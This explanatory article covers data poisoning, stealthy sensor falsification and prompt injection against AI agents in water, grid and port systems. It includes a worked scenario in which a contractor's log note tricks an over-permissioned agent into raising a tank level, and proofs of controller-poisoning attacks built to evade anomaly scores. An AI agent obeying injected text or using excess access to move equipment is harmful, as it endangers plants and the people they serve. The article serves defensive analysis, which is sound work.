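# Data poisoning and over-permissioned AI agents in cyber-physical systems

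## How software, data and AI agents come to move physical equipment

In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and move physical equipment. Examples include port cranes, ships' autopilots, power grids and waterworks. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control such equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office computing. False data can lead these systems to overfill a tank or put a ship on the wrong course. AI agents are a newer concern. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through other software. If an agent has more access than its task needs, a small mistake or an outsider's trick can cause machinery to move.

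### From the valve to the office network

At a water works, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the figure to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the figure with a target that an operator has chosen (the set point), works out how far to open the inlet valve, and signals the valve's motor. Then the sensor measures again. A typical plant contains many of these control loops, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Loops repeat on timescales from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop can determine the set point of another.

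The controller relies only on the sensor's reading. Suppose the set point is *r*, the true level is *y*, and the sensor reads low by *b*. The controller adjusts the valve until the reading, *y* − *b*, equals *r*, which leaves the water at *y* = *r* + *b*. With a set point of four metres and a sensor that reads half a metre low, the tank fills to four and a half metres even though everything except the sensor works as designed. Plants therefore also have safety interlocks, which are independent devices that stop equipment at a physical limit regardless of the control software's commands. For example, a float switch can shut the inlet when the water is just below the rim.

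Water and power companies run their scattered sites remotely through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. Field stations send readings to a control centre by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and operators there monitor the readings on screens and send back commands or new set points. On-site controllers manage the local process between commands, and some devices, such as the protective relays in a power network, can act without any command from the centre. SCADA systems depend heavily on these communication links. NIST describes how the failure of a microwave link in a power company's SCADA system could take a large generating unit offline, cut power to a substation and unbalance the grid. The resulting blackout could also affect refineries and water treatment.

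The systems that plan production and run the business sit above the control centre. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the whole site into levels. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries used the model to show where AI fits into industrial sites. The table below condenses the one in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

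| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small ready-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
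| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to estimate, for example, when a generator will fail, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The table is a year old and includes both established and potential uses without counting either, so it is only a guide to normal practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by cyber security agencies from five countries, states that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors",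 but gives no figures.

Boston Consulting Group and an industry body, the Terminal Industry Committee 4.0, surveyed 103 experts worldwide about AI in ports. Bylett (2026), in *AI commercial returns questioned…*, reported that 62% of the responding companies use or are exploring AI to extract information from shipping documents, and 48% for predictive maintenance. These percentages combine companies already using AI with those only exploring it. Terminals also apply AI to cargo planning and equipment dispatch, which are much more closely tied to the machinery than paperwork is.

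### The data such systems depend on

Engineers build predictive models from historical data. In a fictional example from CISA, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and needs past sensor readings and maintenance records to build the model. This data, including any errors in it, shapes the model before it is put into use.

A working plant runs on live readings of voltage, temperature, pressure and flow. CISA calls these data ephemeral because they describe a passing state of the process, but adds that they can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

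The remaining kind, which is easier to overlook, is the records that plants and ports keep about the system and its work, such as network diagrams, equipment inventories, control logic, alarm thresholds and cargo manifests. A container's declared weight, for instance, goes into the plan for where the crane will put it on the ship. A grid operator may need all of these sources in a single job. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who consults a market manual, reads SCADA data, runs a power flow calculation, checks a line's thermal limit and writes a report. Much of the interest in language models for grids comes from their ability to handle the manual and the report as well as call the software that does the calculation.

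### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model on its own returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, a description of the current situation and a list of tools, which are functions of other software that the agent can call. One tool might look up a pump's temperature, and another might start the pump. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, then the software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model marks the task complete.

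A permission is the right to use a system in a particular way, and is usually tied to the account the agent runs under. Permissions are separate from tools. An agent may have a tool that can change any set point in the plant, but if its account is read-only, the control system will reject the command.

Computer security has a long-standing principle for how much an agent should be allowed to do, called least privilege. NIST's glossary defines it as restricting the access of users, and of programs acting for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". That minimum can change over time, so access that was necessary on Monday may be excessive by Friday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's rights only once, at start-up, and keep relying on an approval that is out of date.

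### How an agent's order reaches a machine

The most direct way for an AI agent to move equipment is to call a machine's functions as tools. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in a simulated factory modelled on a real demonstration line, in which a hexagonal conveyor carries plates between six machines. Each machine offers its functions (move a plate, insert a block, inspect) over OPC UA, a standard protocol for industrial equipment. A small server presents each function to the language model as a tool. The model receives the tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes, while the server holds the machine's network address. When the model selects "move plate", the server calls the machine without human approval and the plate moves. An updated summary of the factory then precedes the model's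 next prompt.

Köhle and colleagues also varied how much of the factory each agent could control. One version gave a single agent the tools of every machine. Another used six agents, each with the tools of its own machine and control of the conveyor at its own edge. Across nine production tasks, with ten runs of each, both versions solved 93% on average, so wider access did not improve the success rate. Only a version with a coordinating agent in charge of the conveyor routed plates around a silently failed segment in all ten runs. Every version had a filter that hid a tool whenever the machines would have rejected the call, such as an inspection with no plate loaded. The filter would not block a harmful action that the machines could carry out. The machines were software stand-ins, but real equipment with the same interface could replace them.

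In a container terminal, the order more often travels through a scheduling system, which tells driverless vehicles where to go and when. Vehicles that arrive early cause queues, and late ones leave cranes idle. *PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the scheduling program itself. The system takes a map of the terminal's roads, a list of vehicles and jobs, and local rules in ordinary language. It retrieves similar past examples, formulates the scheduling problem, writes the code, and runs it in isolation to find and correct errors. It is designed to work without a port specialist, and it succeeded in 87% to 100% of attempts on unfamiliar scenarios, taking 83 seconds on average. However, it checks only for syntax and execution errors, so a program that used a wrong map but ran without errors would pass.

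The agent's program in that design decides where every vehicle goes, although the agent doesn't steer any of them itself. Warehouses use similar software. Amazon has introduced an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate the movement of its warehouse robots, and says it improves their travel time by 10%.

Many systems only advise people. Amazon says another of its systems, Project Eluna, reads live and historical data from warehouses and tells operations staff in plain language where a bottleneck is forming. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype for power grids, built at Argonne National Laboratory, that an engineer can question in conversation. When asked how losing a transmission line would affect the grid, it passes the problem to conventional grid software, checks the solution and explains the result, with a recommendation if one is needed. Its rules require the language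 model to take every figure from that software rather than make it up. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, all the language models tested reached a correct solution every time.

Human review offers some protection, depending on what the reviewer can check. Rojas and colleagues point out that a language model writes correct and incorrect numbers in the same confident tone and format, so an operator cannot tell them apart without rerunning the calculation. A misreported voltage limit can therefore affect a decision about which power stations should run. GridMind's requirement for solver output addresses invented numbers but does less about false inputs, because the checks for convergence and power balance apply to the grid as recorded. If the records show a line as in service when it is out, the answer can pass these checks and still be wrong.

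A ship's bridge uses both direct control and human judgement. A satellite receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates the ship's position from the timing of radio signals from at least four satellites. An autopilot that follows a planned track compares this position with the track and moves the rudder to correct the difference. This control loop works like the water tank's, except that the measurement arrives by radio from outside the ship. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) mainly informs people. Each ship broadcasts its identity, position and course by radio, other ships and shore stations display the broadcasts, and an officer who sees a vessel on a converging course may decide to turn. The position in an AIS message normally comes from the sender's own satellite receiver, so one wrong position can misdirect the ship's autopilot and mislead people watching from elsewhere. AIS messages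 also carry no proof of who sent them.

### False data and excess access

Data can go wrong in two ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is training-data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to build a model or controller, so that it is faulty before anyone uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the result as degraded or biased decisions. Poisoning can also be accidental, and CISA refers to "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Suppose the water works uses a model each evening to forecast demand and calculate the tank's set point. If someone has altered the consumption records used to train the model, it may produce a poor set point on certain days even though every sensor is accurate. Correcting the records does not fix the model until engineers retrain it.

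Operational-data corruption means falsifying the readings or records that a working system relies on, while the model or controller itself is intact. Examples include the sensor that reads half a metre low, if someone has tampered with the reading, and a false weight in a manifest. A false entry in the example library that PortAgent consults also counts, because it changes the language model's input but not its training. Once the readings and records are corrected, the system's later decisions are sound, though water may already have spilled.

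The same false reading can mislead the controller immediately and later become training-data poisoning. The historian stores it with all the other readings, and engineers may later train a model on data from that period, perhaps long after whoever caused the false reading has left.

An AI agent is over-permissioned when its access lets it do more than its task requires. This is true from the moment someone grants the access, even if nothing goes wrong and no data is false. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. They trace such cases to configuration errors, overly broad grants and roles that an agent inherits unintentionally. At the water works, the equivalent would be an agent that writes the weekly report on tank levels but runs under an engineer's account,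 which can also change set points. The agent might change one because it misunderstood something, because a document it read contained text posing as an instruction (prompt injection), or because a false reading prompted it to "correct" a level that was already right. With read-only access, it could still write a wrong report, but it could not move the valve.

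## Threat models: who corrupts what, and how it reaches the physical world

An agent that writes weekly reports under an engineer's account does damage only if it sends a command it should not have sent. Security researchers work out how that might happen by writing a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an adversary can access, knows and wants. These assumptions largely determine the result. Almost any plant will fail against someone who can alter every signal and knows every detail of the design, so a water company learns little about its own risk from a successful attack under those conditions.

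### What the adversary can touch, know and want

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) treats reading data and changing it as separate abilities. An adversary who can only read the signals between a plant and its controller cannot disturb the plant, but can collect material for a later attack. In a replay attack, for example, the adversary records normal readings and later feeds them to the controller while the plant is doing something else. This requires no model of how the plant works. In a covert attack, the adversary alters the commands and also adjusts the readings to hide the effect. This requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm system.

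An attacker has more to tamper with when the target is a machine learning model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists the training data and its labels, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives in use. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. Attackers' knowledge ranges from everything about the model and its training data (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack). Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and describe white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

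An adversary may aim to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong outputs or extract private information. Physical harm usually comes from disruption or wrong outputs, though stolen information can help someone prepare either kind of attack. Teixeira and colleagues count an attack as successful if it drives the plant out of its safe set, the range of conditions the plant can be in without damage.

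The adversary usually also wants to avoid triggering an alarm, because operators who notice an attack can intervene. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of the field by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), calls an attack stealthy if it keeps the detection signal at or below the alarm threshold. Staying stealthy restricts the adversary, because larger falsifications do more damage but are easier to detect.

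Teixeira and colleagues tested several attacks on a laboratory rig with four small water tanks, which a remote computer controlled over a wireless network. An alarm program on the same computer compared incoming readings with a model's predictions. The researchers slowly biased one pump command and one level reading, and a tank overflowed about two and a half minutes later without setting off the alarm. In another trial, they drained a tank through its tap while replaying old readings from one sensor, and the alarm again stayed off. Blocking nine in ten sensor messages hardly changed the water levels while the rig was holding them constant. The damaging attacks depended on plausible false data, which takes more preparation than jamming a signal.

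### Faults with no adversary

A level sensor that reads two metres low has the same effect on the controller whether someone tampered with it or a technician calibrated it badly. Teixeira and colleagues' mathematical model reflects this by representing a physical attack with the same term that engineers use for an equipment fault.

Vassilev and colleagues leave such faults out because their subject is deliberate attack. CISA's guidance for industrial sites covers accidental poisoning, model drift (a model becomes less accurate because the plant no longer matches the training data), and plausible but false answers from language models. An operator deciding where to put safeguards needs this wider list, since a safeguard against the physical effect works regardless of the cause.

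Accidental faults and attacks differ mainly in their pattern of errors. Two sensors rarely fail in the same direction at the same moment unless one mistake affected both, so comparing them catches many faults. An adversary with access to both can make them report the same false value. But faults need no motive or break-in, and every plant has them. An accident caused by a wrong record is good evidence that false data can pass through a particular system and cause damage, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could have put the false data there.

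### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison the waterworks' demand-forecasting model by altering the consumption records in the plant's historian or in a contractor's copy. Engineers train the model on these records and typically test it on others set aside from the same source, so the test data may contain the same false pattern and the model may pass. Once the model is in service, the controller holds the water at whatever wrong set point the model calculates.

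The adversary needs to change the records only once, perhaps months before any damage, and doesn't need access to the plant when the damage occurs. A backdoor's hidden behaviour appears only with its trigger, so the adversary must also influence the live inputs. With any kind of poisoning, the adversary cannot be sure that engineers will use the altered records, or that they won't clean them first.

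Permissions matter even though a forecasting model calls no tools. Suppose the tank overflows at 5 metres and the controller accepts only set points between 3 and 4.2 metres. The poisoned model can then waste electricity or leave the town short of reserve water, but it cannot make the tank overflow, as it could if the controller accepted any number. If an operator reads the forecast and chooses the set point, the result depends on whether they have another way to judge demand.

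### False live readings and records

An adversary can falsify live data at the sensor, on its way to the controller, or in a database that the controller consults. The controller then calculates a sensible response to a situation that does not exist and sends the order under its own authority, so the adversary never needs permission to operate the equipment. If the readings that come back are also false, the order will appear to have worked.

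Anand and colleagues use the number of components an adversary must compromise as a rough indicator of how likely an attack is, treating attacks that require fewer as more likely. This allows designs to be compared without data on past attacks, which is scarce. The indicator is rough because one sensor behind a locked gate may be harder to reach than ten on a badly protected network.

Sensor placement also matters. In an example from Anand and colleagues, seven reservoirs feed one another, and the operator measures the level in one while the system's performance depends on the level in another. An adversary who falsifies the commands to the water supply can do damage where the operator isn't measuring. The review also notes that researchers commonly assume the adversary can alter sensor signals or commands, but not both. This assumption simplifies the analysis but excludes the covert attack,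 which no test on the plant's data can detect if the adversary has perfect knowledge.

False records take longer to cause harm. A false container weight has no physical effect until a crane loads the container, perhaps a day later. That delay gives people a chance to check the record against a physical measurement, such as the load on the crane.

False data can only make a controller take actions it is already allowed to take. A controller that can run only a small pump will fill a tank slowly, whatever data it receives. An AI agent with write access to one tank may overfill that tank, while an agent that manages a whole district could respond by redirecting water from several other tanks.

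### Text that an agent obeys

Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. The model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent's tools have fetched. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to this use of one channel for both data and instructions. Anyone who can write something the agent will later read can try to give it instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the text comes from a third party, not from the agent's user, who is often the victim.

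Suppose that contractors at the waterworks can add notes to the maintenance log but cannot change set points. Someone using a contractor's account writes a note worded as an instruction to raise the tank's level. On Friday, the reporting agent fetches the log, and its software places the note in the same stream of text as the manager's request for a report. The model treats the note as part of its task and selects the tool that changes set points. The control system checks the agent's account, which has an engineer's rights, so it accepts the order and opens the inlet valve.

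*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its threat model around an adversary who changes only what the agent encounters, leaving the model, the developer's instructions and the computers alone. Without breaking into the control system, this adversary can alter documents the agent encounters or publish tools in the hope that an agent will pick them up. An injected instruction may disappear when the session ends, but if the agent saves it in a long-term memory or a reference library, it can influence later sessions too. Researchers often call this poisoning, though it is a form of operational-data corruption.

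A simple rule against following instructions in documents would make agents much less useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change what an agent does. They also describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. In their view, the difference between this and a harmful injection depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. The waterworks, for example, would want its agent to follow a maintenance manual that requires operators to close the inlet before cleaning.

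Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions or add software to filter them, but these defences work only some of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. That error rate might be tolerable if the errors were random, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that designers of systems that read untrusted material may have to assume that prompt injection can succeed, and restrict what the systems can do.

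### The confused deputy

The episode with the maintenance log is a new version of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with legitimate access into using that access on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

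Hardy traces the fault to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct and became dangerous only when someone widened the compiler's permissions. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, a customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, and no customer had one.

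The waterworks agent also acts under two authorities. It read the contractor's note, which came from an account that could not change set points, and sent the order under an account that could. By Hardy's reasoning, the software should treat an order prompted by the note as the contractor's own and refuse it. This is harder with a language model than with a compiler, because once the model has processed the note and the manager's request together, the software may have no reliable way to tell which of them led to the order. Christodorescu and colleagues identify the difficulty of establishing an instruction's source as one of the main gaps in current agent systems.

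The waterworks can more easily change what the agent's account is allowed to do. With read-only access, the agent could not act on the note and move the valve. Write access to one tank would limit the damage to that tank, but an engineer's account may reach every pump on the site. According to Jiang and colleagues, organisations often give agents broad permissions and long-lasting credentials so that the agents can complete their tasks. The trade news site TechInformed reported that, in guidance issued in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described a confused-deputy scenario and warned that excessive privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

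Choosing the right permissions for an agent takes continued effort because they depend on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project, so the agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write on the page. Software could work out the new permissions from the request, but by then the agent has already read text from the page, which could also influence the decision about permissions.

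### Attacks on an operator's AI and attacks carried out with AI

Reports about AI and industrial security often combine two different threats. In one, an adversary manipulates an AI system that the victim uses. In the other, the adversary uses AI as a tool, and the victim may have no AI.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, discusses three incidents from 2025 together. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack organisations that included chemical manufacturers. Researchers used hidden instructions in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate lights, shutters and a boiler. A break-in through a supplier's access stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks, at a cost of £1.9 billion.

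Only the calendar test involved an attack on the victim's own AI, and it was a demonstration by researchers. In the chemical company case, a group used AI to carry out the attack. Kolhe reports that the group breached some of its targets, but describes manipulation of their process controls only as a possibility. The Jaguar Land Rover case shows how much physical production can depend on office computing, but Kolhe's account of it includes AI only as a hypothetical agent doing the same thing. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, and so has a commercial interest in arguing that access control is the answer.

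The distinction affects which defences help. Tight permissions on a waterworks' own agent do not stop a criminal who uses another agent and a stolen password. Limits on ordinary accounts, and interlocks on the equipment, reduce the harm in both cases. A single attack can also combine the two, for example if someone uses AI to write the text that misleads an operator's agent.

### A tank with a falsified sensor

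A worked example can show how much each safeguard contributes. A tank has a floor area of 20 m² and overflows at a depth of 5 m. An AI agent must keep the water at 4 m, its current depth, but someone has falsified the level sensor so that it reads 2 m.

The agent calculates that the tank is short of (4 − 2) × 20 = 40 m³ and starts the pump, but the tank has room for only (5 − 4) × 20 = 20 m³. With a net inflow of 0.05 m³/s after customer use, the tank overflows in 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. The pump keeps running after that because the reading never reaches the 4 m target. It either stays stuck at 2 m or, if the adversary instead subtracts 2 m from each true reading, rises to 3 m as the water reaches the rim and stays there.

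Suppose the waterworks limits each order to 5 m³. One order raises the level by 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 m, which is harmless. Because the agent can issue more orders, the waterworks also requires a person to approve each one. That person sees the same false reading, which shows the tank well below its target, and approves. The fourth order fills the tank and the fifth makes it overflow. An action gate, a check outside the agent that accepts or rejects its orders, would also accept these orders if it relied on the same reading.

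Finally, the waterworks installs a float switch at 4.5 m, which stops the water in every case because it cuts the pump's power without involving the agent, the level sensor or the control software.

| Arrangement | Without the switch | With an independent switch at 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the pump freely | Overflows after 400 seconds | Pump stops after 200 seconds |
| One order, limited to 5 m³ | Level reaches 4.25 m | Switch is not needed |
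| Repeated 5 m³ orders, approved on the false reading | Full to the brim with the fourth order | Pump stops at the end of the second order |

The limit on each order is still useful because it gives people more time to notice the problem. If the agent could issue only one order an hour, the water would take just over three hours to reach the brim, and someone might look into the tank. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. The pump's flow meter could also expose a reading stuck at 2 m, since 5 m³ of water should raise the reading by a quarter of a metre. An adversary who subtracts 2 m from every true reading would pass this check because the displayed level would still rise by the right amount, but neither falsification affects the float.

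The switch protects against only one kind of harm. If the adversary freezes the sensor at 4 m while customers draw 0.05 m³/s, the agent does not run the pump, and the tank's 80 m³ run out in 1,600 seconds. Preventing that requires another device, such as a low-level switch that starts a reserve pump or sounds an alarm.

### Assumptions that decide whether a threat model is realistic

Studies of poisoning usually start with an adversary who can already alter some of the training data. How plausible that is depends on where a plant keeps its data and who can change it. CISA advises operators to identify both, including any vendors with remote or cloud access. Someone who can rewrite the historian may also be able to reach the controllers, and could then cause damage faster than by poisoning a model. Poisoning is a more serious concern where the data is easier to reach than the equipment. CISA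 recommends sending data out of the plant without giving outside systems a permanent way in. This protects the controllers but does not by itself protect the exported copy, and the plant's operators may later get advice from a model trained on that copy.

Researchers are most often generous in assuming how much an adversary knows about the process. In much of the work that Anand and colleagues review, the adversary has complete knowledge of the plant and its detector, which they acknowledge may not reflect practice. The assumption is sensible for testing a defence, because a defence that holds against a fully informed adversary will also hold against a less informed one with the same access. It is less useful for judging how likely a successful attack is. Some attacks need much less knowledge, such as the replay on the four-tank rig, though the researchers still had to know which sensor would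 reveal the missing water. Insiders may know the process well, and outsiders can learn about it from stolen network and logic diagrams. CISA also warns that gathering operational data in one place, as AI projects often require, can help an adversary plan more precise damage.

Whether a successful deception causes physical harm often depends on whether the interlocks are independent. In the four-tank experiment, the alarm program received the same falsified signals as the controller, so the experiment shows what can happen without independent protection. An independent interlock has its own sensor and its own means of stopping the equipment, and nobody can change its limit over the network. A "high level" rule inside the control software looks similar on an operator's screen but fails when the reading it depends on is false. Even a real interlock may be disabled because someone bypassed it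 during maintenance, and CISA lists safety-process bypasses among the risks of introducing AI. CISA also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments.

Interlocks also suit some hazards better than others. A water tank has a fixed rim, so a float switch can detect when the water gets close to it. There is no comparable switch at the edge of a channel for a ship drawn off course by GPS spoofing (the broadcast of false satellite signals), so the ship's safety depends on the crew checking its GPS position against radar, depth or the view from the bridge. Shutting equipment down can also cause harm. An adversary who wants to interrupt a town's water supply may only need to falsely trigger the interlock that stops the pumps.

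## What mathematics proves about controllers and estimators fed false data

The falsified signals in the four-tank experiment got past one alarm program on one laboratory rig, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every system that meets its assumptions. Control theorists have proved such results for poisoned recordings that engineers use to design a controller and for false live readings that a control centre uses to estimate the state of a power grid.

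### Controllers computed from recordings

Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of a plant and design a controller for that model. Accurate models of large systems are hard to obtain, so researchers have developed direct data-driven control, which calculates the controller without a model, from a recording of the plant's inputs and behaviour.

Most of the theory describes the plant in discrete time steps:

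*x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*)

The state *x*(*k*) lists how far quantities such as temperatures and levels are from their targets at step *k*. The input *u*(*k*) is what the controller can adjust. The matrix *A* describes how deviations develop if the input stays at its normal setting, and *B* describes the effect of changing the input. A feedback controller applies *u* = *Kx*, so the plant and controller together follow *x*(*k*+1) = (*A* + *BK*)*x*(*k*). The eigenvalues of *A* + *BK* are the factors by which this closed loop multiplies certain patterns of deviation at each step. The loop is stable if every deviation dies away, which requires every eigenvalue to have a magnitude below 1.

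In a tank with one temperature sensor and one heater, *A* and *B* are ordinary numbers, here *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1. Without extra heat, a deviation of 1 degree from the target temperature shrinks to 0.9 degrees in one step, and each unit of extra heat adds 1 degree. The designer knows neither number but has a recording of two steps. In the first, the tank started 1 degree above the target, received no extra heat and ended 0.9 degrees above it. In the second, it started 0.9 degrees above the target, received one unit of extra heat and ended 1.81 degrees above it.

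Because the tank is linear, the designer can combine these steps to predict others. Adding 1.36 times the first step to −0.4 times the second gives a step that starts at 1 degree, uses −0.4 units of heat and ends at 0.5. So the designer chooses *K* = −0.4 and expects each step to halve any deviation. The real tank does this, since 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With more sensors and inputs, software does the same calculation with matrices, provided the input varied enough during the recording to reveal its effects.

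### A recording that defeats every stable design

Suppose an attacker alters the recording before the designer uses it. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) considered an alteration that makes the plant appear to follow *A* + *δI* instead of *A*, where *I* is the identity matrix and the attacker chooses the number *δ*. They proved that if |*δ*| is at least 2, every gain *K* that stabilises the apparent plant destabilises the real one. The attacker must be able to read the recording and change the stored states, but doesn't need to know *A*, *B* or the design method.

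On the poisoned data, the closed loop appears to be (*A* + *BK*) + *δI*. Adding *δI* to a matrix adds *δ* to each of its eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue *λ* of the real loop appears as *λ* + *δ*. The designer has made the apparent loop stable, which means |*λ* + *δ*| < 1, so |*λ*| ≥ |*δ*| − |*λ* + *δ*| > 2 − 1 = 1. Every eigenvalue of the real loop therefore has a magnitude above 1, so deviations grow.

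For the heated tank, *δ* = 2 makes *a* appear to be 2.9. A designer who again wants deviations to halve at each step chooses *K* = −2.4, because 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5. The real loop multiplies each deviation by 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5, so a deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, as the controller overcorrects more at each step.

Choosing a different stable design would not help. The apparent tank is stable for any *K* between −3.9 and −1.9, and the real one for any *K* between −1.9 and 0.1, so no gain stabilises both. With *δ* = 1.5, the two ranges overlap between −1.9 and −1.4, and a designer who chose *K* = −1.6 would get a stable tank. Digge and colleagues also proved that, in general, this type of alteration cannot guarantee instability when *δ* is below 2, though it may still cause it.

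The simplest way to create the illusion is to add *δ* times each step's starting state to that step's recorded result. In the tank's recording, this changes the first result from 0.9 to 2.9. The second step still starts at 0.9, so anyone who reads the recording as one continuous run will see the temperature jump. This method suits data stored as separate one-step tests. For continuous recordings, Digge and colleagues give a procedure that rewrites the whole sequence so that each step starts where the last one ended. With the same heater inputs, the tank's temperatures change from 1, 0.9 and 1.81 to 1, 2.9 and 9.41.

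Another simulation used a chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, a recording of 15 steps, and *δ* = −2. The design software reported a stable controller, but on the real reactor model every eigenvalue was outside the stable range. Adding moderate measurement noise did not change this.

### How noticeable the alteration is

The attack's obvious weakness is that it has to alter the data by an amount Digge and colleagues call relatively large. The rewritten reactor recording grew exponentially within the 15 steps, and an engineer who knows that a warm tank cools down would not accept data in which a 1-degree deviation nearly triples without extra heat. The inequality in the proof also gives the designer a way to check the data. If a plant is stable on its own, a shift of 2 or more always makes it appear unstable, so a designer who knows that the plant normally settles can detect the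 alteration. This check doesn't help with a plant that is unstable without control, because the shift can make such a plant appear stable.

The theorem also assumes that the plant is linear and that sensors measure its full state. Real equipment is often close to linear near its normal operating point, but less so as deviations grow.

*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) addressed part of the objection about prior knowledge. In the paper, the designer has a set of models that could describe the plant and uses them to calculate an anomaly score for the recording. For each model, the software measures how far each recorded state is from the model's prediction, scales the differences by the expected noise, squares them and adds them up. The score is the smallest of these totals, so a high score means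 that no model in the set explains the data.

Tsuboi and colleagues looked for alterations that leave this score unchanged for any recording. They proved that if such an alteration multiplies each state by a matrix and adds an offset, the offset must be zero and the matrix must stay the same throughout. Once the states are scaled by the noise, the matrix can only rotate or reflect them. It must also turn every plausible version of *A* into another. Such an alteration changes the coordinates in which the plant appears to move but preserves the eigenvalues of *A*, so a plant that settles on its own still appears to do so.

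In the simplest example, an attacker reverses the sign of every recorded state. The heated tank's temperatures become −1, −0.9 and −1.81, which fit *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −1 exactly. A designer who wants a closed-loop factor of 0.5 chooses *K* = 0.4, since 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. On the real tank the factor is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, because the controller adds heat when the tank is too warm.

This alteration would fool a designer who knows only that the tank cools down, but not one who also knows that the heater warms it. The theorem assumes no prior knowledge of *B*, but for most real equipment, engineers usually know which way a valve or heater acts. The sign change also doesn't guarantee instability. A designer aiming to reduce deviations by 15% per step would choose *K* = 0.05, and the real loop would multiply deviations by 0.95 per step, so they would still shrink, by 5%.

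Tsuboi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated suspension system. With the original data, the closed loop's largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.924. They compared their alteration with random noise and with an earlier method that searches for damaging changes but ignores the anomaly score.

| Alteration | Size | Anomaly score | Largest eigenvalue of the real loop |
|---|---|---|---|
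| Score-preserving | 23.17 | Practically zero | 2.674 |
| Earlier method, large change | 21.35 | 22,100 | 1.234 |
| Earlier method, small change | 1.46 | 3,010 | 1.143 |
| Random noise | 16.36 | 60,200 | 0.948 |

The low score was easy to achieve because the data contained no noise and the designer accepted every possible linear model. Any recording that fitted some linear model exactly would have scored zero. The continuous version of Digge and colleagues' alteration would also have passed. The theorem is the stronger result, since it also covers designers who know something about *A*. The alteration also had to be large, since the loop remained stable when the researchers reduced its size to about 9.

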